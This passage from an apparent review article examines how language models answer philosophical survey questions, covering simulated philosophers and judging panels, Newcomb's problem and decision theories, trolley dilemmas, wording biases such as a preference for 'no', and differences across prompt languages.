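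For comparison, Kumagae and Kaneko invented respondents by drawing each answer separately from the real percentages, so that someone's vote had no connection with their view of abortion. These respondents scored 1.16 and 1.25, better than any of the six models. The comparison slightly favors this method, because it uses the real percentages and the models had to guess them. Larger models or more reasoning sometimes closed that gap, but no model in any setting matched a simple statistical method that also kept the links between pairs of questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) similarly finds that current frontier models estimate average opinion moderately well but still understate how much opinions vary.

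### The missing 81 percent

The real philosophers gave 5,281 answers in total, about 19 percent of the possible number, or about 53 per question. The models gave between 100 and 194 answers per question.

People presumably skip questions they have no firm view on, so the 53 who answer may be more opinionated than the other 224, which would raise the human variance. The models' figures include many responses to questions that the real philosopher did not answer. A fairer comparison would exclude these.

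The missing answers weaken the analysis of how views fit together even more. If philosophers skipped questions at random, only about ten of the 277 would have answered both questions in any given pair, and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise. The real overlap may be larger, since people who answer one question often answer others, but the 22.4 percent is still a rough figure.

This also affects Shi and Haupt's claim that the models organise disagreement along the wrong lines. The models' main scales were mostly about a single topic, such as consciousness for GPT-4o, while the main human scale mixed logic, metaphysics and the mind. Across all pairs of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlations matched the human ones best, with a score of 0.156, where 1 would be a perfect match. But even a model with exactly the true structure would have scored well below 1 against such noisy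 data.

The accuracy of individual answers is easier to assess, because each simulated answer can be compared with a real one. Shi and Haupt report the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.25 is one step, for example from agnostic to lean toward. Averaged over the models, the error was 0.11 on whether other people have minds, 0.40 on capital punishment and 0.49, almost two steps, on immortality. In the philosophy of religion, Llama 3.1 8B had a typical error of 0.69, which is more than the 0.5 maximum error from answering "agnostic" to every question.

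The models were worst at predicting views on religion and on some contested moral questions. A philosopher's job and training are weak evidence of their view on the death penalty, so any guess from these profiles will often be wrong. Temperature 0 also prevents a model from expressing its uncertainty by varying its guesses.

### Training on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt also tried to fix the problem by training Llama 3.1 8B on answers from the 2009 survey. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. In each of the 3,434 pairs, the better response was a philosopher's real answer and the worse one was its reverse, with "accept" changed to "reject".

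Training brought the mix of strong and weak correlations between questions closer to the human mix, reducing the measured mismatch by 60 percent. The trained model had roughly the right number of strong correlations, but most of them were between the wrong questions. The match on particular pairs of questions rose only from 0.064 to 0.083.

Meanwhile the variance of the answers fell by a third, from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the model now gave the same answer for every philosopher. Answers on whether abortion is permissible became less varied, but those on environmental ethics became much more varied.

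Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have fit its training examples too closely, that there may have been too few of them, or that the method pushes a model towards a single "correct" position. The last explanation seems especially plausible if the training examples contained no profiles, and the paper does say that the 2009 data lack explicit background information. The model would then be trained on conflicting answers to the same prompt, such as accepting and rejecting physicalism. It can't match both, so it tends to give the more common one. A reward model trained on the verdicts of many philosophers, with no record of who gave which, would have the same problem.

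### Physicists and philosophers of science

An earlier study, *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025), had more encouraging results for averages. It simulated 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had taken a survey on scientific realism. Scientific realists hold that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. Instrumentalists hold that theories are tools for making predictions. Each person had rated 30 statements from 0 to 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo rated the same statements in that person's place.

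The simulated and real average ratings differed by 8.4 points for the physicists and 8.9 for the philosophers. On "Electrons exist", the simulated physicists came within 0.3 points of the real ones. The simulated physicists were also more realist than the simulated philosophers of science, as in the real data, but by 2.3 points instead of 4.3. Newer models did no better on the physicists, with differences of 8.6 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano.

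The philosophers' prompts stated their position in the debate, such as structural realism, while the physicists' prompts gave only their field, type of work and experience. Even so, the philosophers were not much easier to simulate on average.

Here too the simulated people disagreed less than the real ones. The standard deviation of their ratings was smaller by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 points for philosophers. The model's ratings of each statement formed a bell curve, while people's ratings were spread across the scale or clustered at one end.

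The simulated respondents were also less realist than the real ones, by 7.7 points for the physicists and 5.6 for the philosophers. Many of the real respondents gave realist statements very high ratings, so GPT-3.5-turbo could look less realist just by avoiding the ends of the scale, even if it doesn't lean towards instrumentalism.

Avoiding the ends of the scale could also explain why the model seemed more coherent. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera reversed the ratings of instrumentalist statements, so that a consistent realist would have high numbers throughout, and counted less variation in a respondent's numbers as more coherence. The simulated respondents scored higher than the real ones, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera remark, provocatively by their own account, that greater coherence might make machines better philosophers than humans.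 But someone who gives every statement 50 also gets a perfect score on this measure, without holding any position.

### One judge in place of a panel

None of these studies had a model mark essays, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. They do suggest two ways a judge told to speak for a panel could go wrong.

The judge might give every panellist a score near the real average, much as GPT-3.5-turbo did with its ratings. The panel's average would then be roughly right, though an error of 8 or 9 points in 100, almost a full point out of ten, is enough to reverse the order of two similar essays. Without the spread in scores, the developer also couldn't distinguish an essay that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the panel admires and half thinks is badly mistaken.

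Or the judge might give every panellist the majority's opinion, as a model at temperature 0 tends to do, which also changes the average. Suppose a panel has 60 moral realists and 40 anti-realists, and each gives one extra point to an essay that defends their own side. If two essays are equally good, the realist one gains 0.6 points on average and the anti-realist one gains 0.4, so the panel leans towards realism by 0.2 points. If the judge makes all 100 panellists realists, the lean grows to one point.

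There is some evidence from economics that models are least reliable where a panel would be most useful. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a standing panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models mostly agreed with the experts' consensus but did systematically worse when the experts were divided. If the same pattern holds in philosophy, a judge could stand in for a panel on whether other people have minds, where philosophers mostly agree and a panel is hardly needed, but would be much less trustworthy on normative ethics, where philosophers are divided.

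A developer who wants varied views on a simulated panel would be safer assigning the views directly, in the proportions that the PhilPapers Survey found, than giving each panellist a specialism. Shi and Haupt's results suggest that a simulated philosopher of biology would hold the biological view because of the specialism's name. If the developer assigns the views, the disagreement comes from the developer, who would still need to check that the simulated anti-realist marks essays as real anti-realists do.

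## Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, a question in the PhilPapers Survey, comes from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Language models nearly always give the opposite answer to the one most philosophers who specialise in decision theory give. A judge model with the same leaning might mark down essays that defend the specialists' answer, so the source of the leaning matters.

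The problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The player can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99 percent of previous cases has already guessed what the player will do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the guess was one-boxing, and otherwise left the box empty.

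### Two arguments and three theories

As *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts, Nozick argued that there are two seemingly valid ways to reason about this. One relies on the predictor's record. Someone who takes one box will probably find the million in it, and someone who takes both will probably find the opaque box empty. The average winnings are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
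- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The other argument starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 either way, so it "dominates" one-boxing. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the dilemma as a conflict between dominance and maximising expected utility (the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

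The conflict depends on which probabilities one uses. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the player makes a certain choice. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so the theory recommends it. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice would cause. The choice can't change what is in the box, so the probability of the million, call it *q*, is the same for both options. Taking one box then has an expected value of *q* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so the theory recommends taking both.

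Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats a decision as the output of a procedure and favors the output that would have the best results. To be so accurate, the predictor must have worked out what the player's procedure would produce. If that output is "one box", the predictor probably foresaw it and supplied the million. The theory therefore gives the same average payoffs as evidential decision theory and recommends taking one box.

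One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly, and that even a one-boxer who gets the million has passed up an extra $1,000. A causal decision theorist would commit to one-boxing before the prediction, because the commitment could cause the predictor to put the million in the box. The two sides disagree about what to do once the contents of the boxes are fixed.

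The theories conflict even when the predictor is much less than 99 percent accurate. If the transparent box contains *s* and the opaque box might contain *L*, one-boxing has the higher average payoff when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 1/2 + *s*/(2*L*). With $1,000 and $1 million, that is 50.05 percent.

### What people choose

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 31 percent of philosophers favoured one box and 39 percent favoured two. The question received 1,071 answers, and 714 respondents skipped it or were not familiar enough with it, the most for any of the 40 main questions.

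Specialists are much less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 21 percent of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured one box and 73 percent favoured two. In the 100 departments chosen for comparison with 2009, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers in only two fields, aesthetics (14 respondents) and ancient philosophy (17). Decision theorists may favour two boxes because they understand the arguments better than other people do. They may also have learned from teachers who treated causal decision theory as the standard view.

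One-boxing is more popular outside philosophy. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist who has gathered many polls on the problem, found that respondents in the larger ones split almost evenly, with slightly more choosing one box. In a 2013 survey on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by 63 percent to 7 percent.

### What models choose

In December 2024, Oesterheld and his co-authors reported that models that were better at decision theory were more likely to one-box. So were models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots.

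The benchmark DTBench measures skill in decision theory separately from opinion. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. A model could answer all 407 correctly while favouring any of the decision theories.

Even if all models lean towards evidential decision theory, more capable models' skill at working out what it recommends does not fully explain the differences in their attitudes. The researchers compared questions testing attitude and understanding about the same scenario. A model's general capability still helped predict its attitude after they accounted for how well it understood that scenario.

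In more recent data from the same researchers, the correlation between skill and preferring evidential answers is 0.8 across all models, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's. (On DTBench, evidential and functional decision theory mostly recommend the same answers.) But the preference correlates just as strongly with the release dates of Anthropic's flagship models, so it could have come from anything that changed between releases, including the training text. The skill questions are also becoming too easy to distinguish the strongest models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of them correctly.

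*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from June 2025, informally polled nine models with web search turned off, asking each: "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" All nine chose one box, though Mistral Small 3.1 did so only after being told to choose. Qwen3 justified its choice by citing evidential decision theory, while Claude Sonnet 4 compared the problem to playing a game against a perfect copy of itself.

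An early 2026 post, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, repeated the exercise with newer models. Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 all chose one box. The prompt asked for their "personal" answers, which may have affected the results, but the author says that asking what they think also produced one-boxing. In the 2026 poll that gave each model the PhilPapers questions five times, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 one-boxed in every run.

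There is at least one exception. The pollster behind those repeated runs later found that Claude Fable 5 two-boxed under the default wording, but one-boxed when the prompt told it to ignore the philosophers' consensus and think about its own position. When other researchers asked Fable 100 times which decision theory is correct, it always chose functional decision theory, which recommends one-boxing. Under the default wording, Fable may have been reporting what philosophers think.

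The early 2026 post also covered Sleeping Beauty, a probability puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say one-half, because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say one-third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

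All seven models favoured one-third in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and they tended to be more confident about this than about Newcomb's problem. Of 429 philosophers surveyed, only 28 percent chose one-third, while 19 percent chose one-half and 40 percent were agnostic. But the 13 decision theorists who answered favoured one-third by 54 percent to 8. The models therefore agree with the specialists on Sleeping Beauty but not on Newcomb's problem, so a general habit of deferring to specialists can't explain both answers. After reading a series of posts for one-half and some discussion, Claude sometimes switched to one-half, with 55 percent confidence.

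### Replacing the million with $1,001

Anyone unsure which theory is right has a reason to take one box in the original problem. One-boxing gains almost a million dollars if the one-boxers are right, while two-boxing gains only $1,000 if the two-boxers are right. The writer Brian Tomasik suggested reversing this by replacing the million with $1,001. One-boxing would then gain only a dollar, even with a perfect predictor, so uncertainty would favour taking both boxes.

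*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* asked the models whether this change would alter their answers. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer. Of the other six, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking two boxes, though Gemini became much less confident in taking one box.

DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was right 99 percent of the time and calculated the averages:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
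- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

At this accuracy, all three theories recommend taking both boxes. Evidential and functional decision theory recommend one box again only if the accuracy exceeds 2,001/2,002, or about 99.95 percent, while causal decision theory recommends both boxes at any accuracy. DeepSeek switched from one box with 70 percent confidence to two boxes with 95 percent confidence.

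Evidential decision theory requires following expected-value calculations, so a principled evidentialist who assumes 99 percent accuracy has to switch, as DeepSeek did. The post suggests, however, that a model that switches was not reasoning from principle. Claude's answer agreed, adding that such a model would merely have been following expected-value calculations. Grok calculated nearly the same averages as DeepSeek but stayed with one box, which none of the three theories recommends on those numbers.

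Staying with one box makes sense if the predictor is perfect. Claude seems to have assumed this, since it compared winning $1,001 with $1,000. The question did not give the predictor's accuracy, so Claude and DeepSeek may have applied the same principle to different assumptions. A model could also stay because it had chosen one box earlier in the conversation, or switch because it was unsure which theory is right, as Tomasik recommends.

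A better test would state the predictor's accuracy and use prizes that make the right answer under each theory obvious. Suppose the opaque box might contain $2,000. Taking only that box then has the higher expected value if the predictor is right more than 75 percent of the time. At 60 percent accuracy, one box is worth $1,200 on average and both are worth $1,800. At 90 percent, these values are reversed. If the two versions were given in separate conversations, a model that followed evidential or functional decision theory would take both boxes at 60 percent and one at 90. A model that followed causal decision theory would always take both, and one that had only learned the famous answer would always take one.

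### The Smoking Lesion

Evidential and functional decision theory agree about Newcomb's problem, so the post used another case to tell them apart. In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Someone who would enjoy smoking whether or not they have the lesion must decide whether to smoke.

In its simplest form, evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion and therefore of cancer. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, because smoking won't affect the risk of cancer. Functional decision theory also recommends smoking, because the lesion does not depend on the person's decision procedure. All six models that answered chose to smoke, although Kimi gave its answer with little confidence. The table compares the models' choices with the theories' recommendations.

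| | $1 million, 99% accuracy | $1,001, 99% accuracy | Smoking Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | both boxes | both boxes | smoke |
| Evidential decision theory, simple form | one box | both boxes | don't smoke |
| Functional decision theory | one box | both boxes | smoke |
| DeepSeek and Kimi | one box | both boxes | smoke |
| Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok | one box | one box | smoke |

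The comparison is rough because the prompts did not include the predictor's 99 percent accuracy. If all the models assumed that accuracy, only DeepSeek and Kimi match functional decision theory throughout, and if they all assumed a perfect predictor, only the other four do.

The post cautiously concludes that the models are closest to functional decision theory. But it acknowledges that a more sophisticated evidentialist might also smoke. Someone who notices a craving may already have the evidence about their lesion, so smoking would add no more. Philosophers also usually present the Smoking Lesion as a case where refusing to smoke is a mistake, and a model could have learned that answer without having any general theory.

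### Why the models agree

The models may have learned to one-box from their training text. Academic philosophy would, if anything, push them towards two-boxing, but the forum LessWrong contains many arguments for one-boxing. Some of the answers in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* call the predictor "Omega", a name common on the forum. But none of the nine answers cites functional decision theory, which is odd if the forum was their main source. The author also reports pilot results in which models cooperated with a copy of themselves less often than they one-boxed, though the two problems have a similar structure. This suggests that they had learned an answer to Newcomb's problem more than a theory that covers both problems.

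Another possibility is that human raters prefer one-boxing because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative, and that training on their preferences teaches models to prefer it too. No direct evidence supports this, but later training can change a model's views on decision theory. In a small 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two players who cooperated did better than two who defected, but each gained a point by defecting whatever the other did. The training rewarded defection, which causal decision theory recommends. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. The researchers designed the games to produce this effect, and causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, so the result doesn't explain the models' agreement.

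More capable models are more likely to one-box, which suggests that better reasoning leads to one-boxing, perhaps because it is correct. But most of the specialists two-box, and they presumably reason well about decision theory too. The models' unanimity adds little support for one-boxing, because their training overlaps so much.

Models may also one-box on the grounds that they are predictable. DeepSeek-R1 gave this reason in 2025, saying that it was deterministic, so a good predictor would foresee its choice. A reader of the 2026 post suggested that this explains all the models' answers. A better objection than the author's is that the predictor is accurate by stipulation, so a human player who accepts this has the same reason to take one box. The author replied that models normally run with some randomness, which is a weak objection because a model that one-boxes in every run is easy to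 predict anyway.

Researchers could test most of these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same text, except with all discussion of decision theory removed for one copy. They would test both copies before and after training on human preferences, using unfamiliar versions of the problem with stated prizes and accuracies. The copy that read about decision theory should one-box more from the start if the text is responsible, and both copies should one-box more after preference training if raters are responsible. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether one-boxing increases with capability even in models that have never read about the problem. Researchers could also ask each model to advise a human player and a copy of itself, each facing an equally accurate predictor. If one-boxing comes from models' knowledge of their own predictability, they should recommend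 it more often to the copy than to the human.

Training large models twice is expensive, and small ones may not follow the problem well enough. Comparing existing models before and after their training as assistants would be a cheaper start, but it would not separate the raters' influence from that of the rest of the training.

None of these experiments would show that one-boxing is correct. Models that had never read about the problem might one-box because they had found the better argument, or because they tend to pick whichever option they associate with the larger prize. Varying the prizes and the predictor's accuracy would help distinguish these explanations. But passing every such test would only show that a model applies evidential or functional decision theory consistently, and a causal decision theorist would still consider one-boxing a mistake.

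## Trolley problems and other sacrificial dilemmas

In the 2026 poll that gave each model the PhilPapers Survey five times, every model chose to switch the trolley to the side track in every run, and none ever chose to push the man off the footbridge. These are also the most popular answers among philosophers. On Newcomb's problem, the models' answers also matched one another but differed from the specialists'.

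Philosophers disagree much more than the models do. About 1,740 philosophers answered each question. In the switch case, 63 percent would switch and 13 percent would not. In the footbridge case, 22 percent would push and 56 percent would not. The rest gave some other answer. If the same people answered both questions, between 19 and 56 percent of them share the models' pair of answers, which is to switch but not push.

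That pair of answers fits several moral theories. A deontologist can reach it through the rule against using a person as a means. A virtue ethicist can say that a kind person might pull a lever but could not throw a stranger to his death. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best outcomes if people generally followed them, can object that letting bystanders push strangers off bridges would make people afraid to stand on bridges. A consequentialist who judges each act by its own outcome might doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley. The pair rules out only simpler views, such as that only the number of deaths matters or that one must never kill.

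### Models that push

Some models do say yes to pushing when the question changes. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated a 2025 experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, which had found that o1-mini, a reasoning model (one that generates reasoning before it answers), gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that judges outcomes by total well-being. Both studies count "yes" to switching or pushing as utilitarian.

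Himmelreich tested two reasoning models (o3 and o3-mini) and two others (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). The original prompt named the problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" or the equivalent question about pushing. He then changed one thing at a time, either reversing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", describing the case in full, or asking whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers in 100 runs of each prompt.

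| Case and model | Original | Reversed order | Described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

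GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69 percent of the runs behind its 14 percent figure, so that figure is weak evidence of reluctance to switch. Himmelreich thinks the words "Should I" triggered its safety training because they sound like a request for advice. With the other two prompts, it nearly always said yes.

He concludes that all four models are utilitarian by default on the switch case. The figures for "permissible" don't support this, because most deontologists also think switching is permissible. A utilitarian differs in believing that the bystander *must* switch. The figures for the described case are better evidence, since that prompt asks what one should do. But 63 percent of philosophers would switch too, and most of them are not consequentialists.

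In the footbridge case, the reasoning models often refused to answer the original prompt (o3-mini in 86 percent of runs), so their low figures on that prompt partly reflect refusals. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini's answer was to push in 71 percent of runs and o3's in 43 percent. But o3 called pushing permissible in only 9 percent. These results conflict, because every moral theory treats what someone should do as permissible. The prompts also differ in that only one describes the case, so o3 may have recognised the problem by name in the other and given the well-known answer.

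GPT-4o-mini did the opposite, calling pushing permissible in 92 percent of runs but almost never saying that the user should push. Someone could consistently hold that pushing is allowed but not required. However, GPT-4o-mini also said "yes" to switching when another prompt reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may depend little on the details of either case.

Results changed even when the prompt was identical. GPT-4o's answer to the original switch question was yes in 30 percent of runs on 5 March 2026 and in 14 percent nine days later, although the model version was the same. Himmelreich suspects that a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model, caused the drop.

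All four of these models are old, but newer ones also disagree about the footbridge. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with and without deliberation, and they disagreed about whether pushing the stranger is permissible and which moral theory supports their verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called pushing impermissible because it uses the stranger as a mere means. The unanimity in the 2026 poll may therefore depend on which models it included and how it worded the question. The poll also ran each model only five times, so it could have missed a model that occasionally chooses to push.

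According to MINT Lab's research overview *Language Model Moral Competence*, Fränken and colleagues generated new dilemmas in 2024 and found that GPT-4 and Claude 2, like people, judged harm used as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect. Models that refuse to push the man in the footbridge dilemma may therefore not just be repeating a famous answer.

It is also unclear what a model's willingness to push one person to save others would show. Himmelreich cites the philosopher Guy Kahane, who doubts that such answers reveal utilitarian commitments even in people. They may be associated with self-centred attitudes rather than impartial concern for everyone's good.

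### Reasons before and after the choice

If a verdict fits several theories, a model's reasons might show which one it relies on. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 cases in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups have one to five members each and differ in age, gender, fitness or social status.

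Samway and colleagues sorted the models' reasons into 16 kinds, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. The consequentialist kinds include saving the most lives and saving whoever will contribute most in future, while the deontological kinds include treating everyone equally and protecting the vulnerable. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, applied these labels. The main measure is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 to +1.

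Each model answered in two ways, once reasoning before it chose and once choosing before it explained. The table gives averages over all the models. "Extra lives saved" is the share a model saved of the additional people it could have saved by always choosing the larger group.

| | Reasons first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, all cases | +0.052 | +0.230 |
| Gap, age cases | +0.364 | +0.576 |
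| Gap, gender cases | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Gap, social status cases | −0.042 | +0.103 |
| Gap, fitness cases | +0.028 | +0.243 |
| Extra lives saved | 79% | 64% |

The order matters, since consequentialist reasons make up about 53 percent of the total when they come before the choice and about 62 percent when they come after it. On average, then, reasoning before the choice leans slightly towards consequentialism, although the paper's abstract says it tends to favour deontology. The abstract's claim holds only for the cases about gender and social status.

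When the models chose first, they gave more consequentialist reasons but saved fewer people. The way the reasons were labeled may explain this odd result. A model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals will probably mention the doctor's future contribution, which is labeled consequentialist. A model that saves the five might say that all lives are equal, which is labeled deontological, although utilitarians believe it too. In the study, models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often.

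The difference in choices also makes the difference in reasons harder to interpret. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that choose first rely on associations with the groups and then construct a justification. But these models made different choices, so they needed different reasons. It would be better to compare only the cases where a model made the same choice whether it gave its choice or its reasons first. The researchers also checked the judge's labels against human ones only for answers that gave the reasons first. The judge did well on those (0.82 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect), but it could be less reliable on explanations given after the choice.

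Each model's balance of reasons depended heavily on the case. Every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size, and the difference was larger in more capable models. This is partly inevitable, because nobody can appeal to saving more lives when the numbers are equal. A deontologist also has no general objection to saving five people instead of one when the car will hit somebody anyway. Unlike the footbridge case, these choices don't require using anyone as a means, so they are a poor test of whether a model would accept using someone that way.

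Training also changed the reasons models gave. In five of six pairs, the reasoning model gave more consequentialist reasons than a similar ordinary model, and the average difference across the six pairs was significant. Training on preferences between responses moved three of four models towards deontological reasons, but all four became more likely to save the larger group.

Models may also hold these preferences more rigidly than people do. MINT Lab describes a study by Ahmad and Takemoto that tested 52 models on similar driving dilemmas and found that they tended to show human preferences in a more extreme form. GPT-4 scored above 0.9 on a measure of how strongly a feature of the case sways the choice, while people scored about 0.6.

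### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

A model's refusal to push someone in front of the trolley could reflect a duty not to kill, a preference for doing nothing, or a preference for the word "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested these possibilities in four studies, reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*.

Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to 285 people from a representative US sample. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought, and on these the models were more altruistic than the people. On the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often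 than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

That last detail counts against deontology as the explanation. Sometimes doing nothing breaks a moral rule, such as the rule against breaking promises, and a deontologist would then favour acting. Psychologists call the preference for inaction omission bias. People have it too, but it was stronger in the models.

The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. The models still tended to choose inaction but also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The participants' answers stayed fairly stable.

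The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One version asked whether the writer was in the wrong for doing something, and the other asked whether the writer would be in the wrong for not doing it. 404 Media reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. Answering "no" to both versions is reasonable if either choice would be fine, but that can't fully explain the models' larger gap, because people answered the same questions.

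Cheung and colleagues' final study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. Neither the version trained only to predict text nor Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had either bias. Cheung and colleagues conclude that training models to be chatbots probably causes the biases. Centaur is the better comparison, because a model that hadn't learned to answer questions might appear unbiased just by answering almost at random. The study tested only one family of models, and others may differ.

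The preference for "no" also appears outside moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests and found that they tended to say "no" instead, even when "no" signalled agreement. Replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" in English raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. Moral verdicts also changed when Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

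GPT-4o tended toward inaction on the dilemmas in Cheung and colleagues' study, but it nearly always switched the trolley when Himmelreich described the switch case to it. Its general tendency toward inaction therefore doesn't determine its answer to every dilemma. It may have learned the usual answer to the switch case because the case is so familiar.

### One dilemma in two wordings

Two questions about the footbridge show how to tell a theory from a wording effect:

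- Is it permissible to push the man?
- Is it wrong to push the man?

An act is permissible exactly when it is not wrong, so anyone consistent who is asked whether an act is permissible and whether it is wrong must answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. "Should he push?" and "Should he refrain from pushing?" would not work as well, because someone who thinks both choices are acceptable could answer "no" to each.

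These two questions can reveal a preference for "no", but they can't distinguish a deontologist from someone who always favours inaction. To tell them apart, we need a case where inaction breaks a rule. Suppose a woman promised her dying father that she would send his savings to his rowing club. If she does nothing, the money will go to a hospital and do far more good. The table shows how four respondents would answer: a consequentialist who accepts the stated outcomes, a deontologist who thinks the promise still binds her, and two people with no moral theory.

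| Question | Consequentialist | Deontologist | Always says "no" | Always favours inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible to push the man? | yes | no | no | no |
| Is it wrong to push the man? | no | yes | no | yes |
| Is it permissible for her to do nothing? | yes | no | no | yes |
| Is it wrong for her to do nothing? | no | yes | no | no |

A pollster who asked only the first question could not tell the last three columns apart. All four questions together separate them.

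Real models' answers vary between runs, so a pollster would have to repeat each question many times. Suppose a model says that pushing is permissible in 30 percent of runs and that it is wrong in 40 percent. The two figures should add up to 100 but add up to 70. If a preference for "no" lowers both equally, it lowers each by 15 points. Without it, the model would call pushing permissible in 45 percent of runs and wrong in 55, which would make it nearly undecided. But someone who asked only the first question would report that the model opposes pushing 70 percent of the time, and someone who asked only the second would report that it accepts pushing 60 percent of the time.

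The correction is rough because the wording might not affect both questions equally. Answer order can also matter, so researchers should vary it separately. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates a model's stance on a dilemma from the effects of answer order and wording.

### The language of the prompt

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models on moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The questions came from four collections and covered much more than sacrificial dilemmas. One collection had human verdicts gathered separately in each language. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the majority verdict, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

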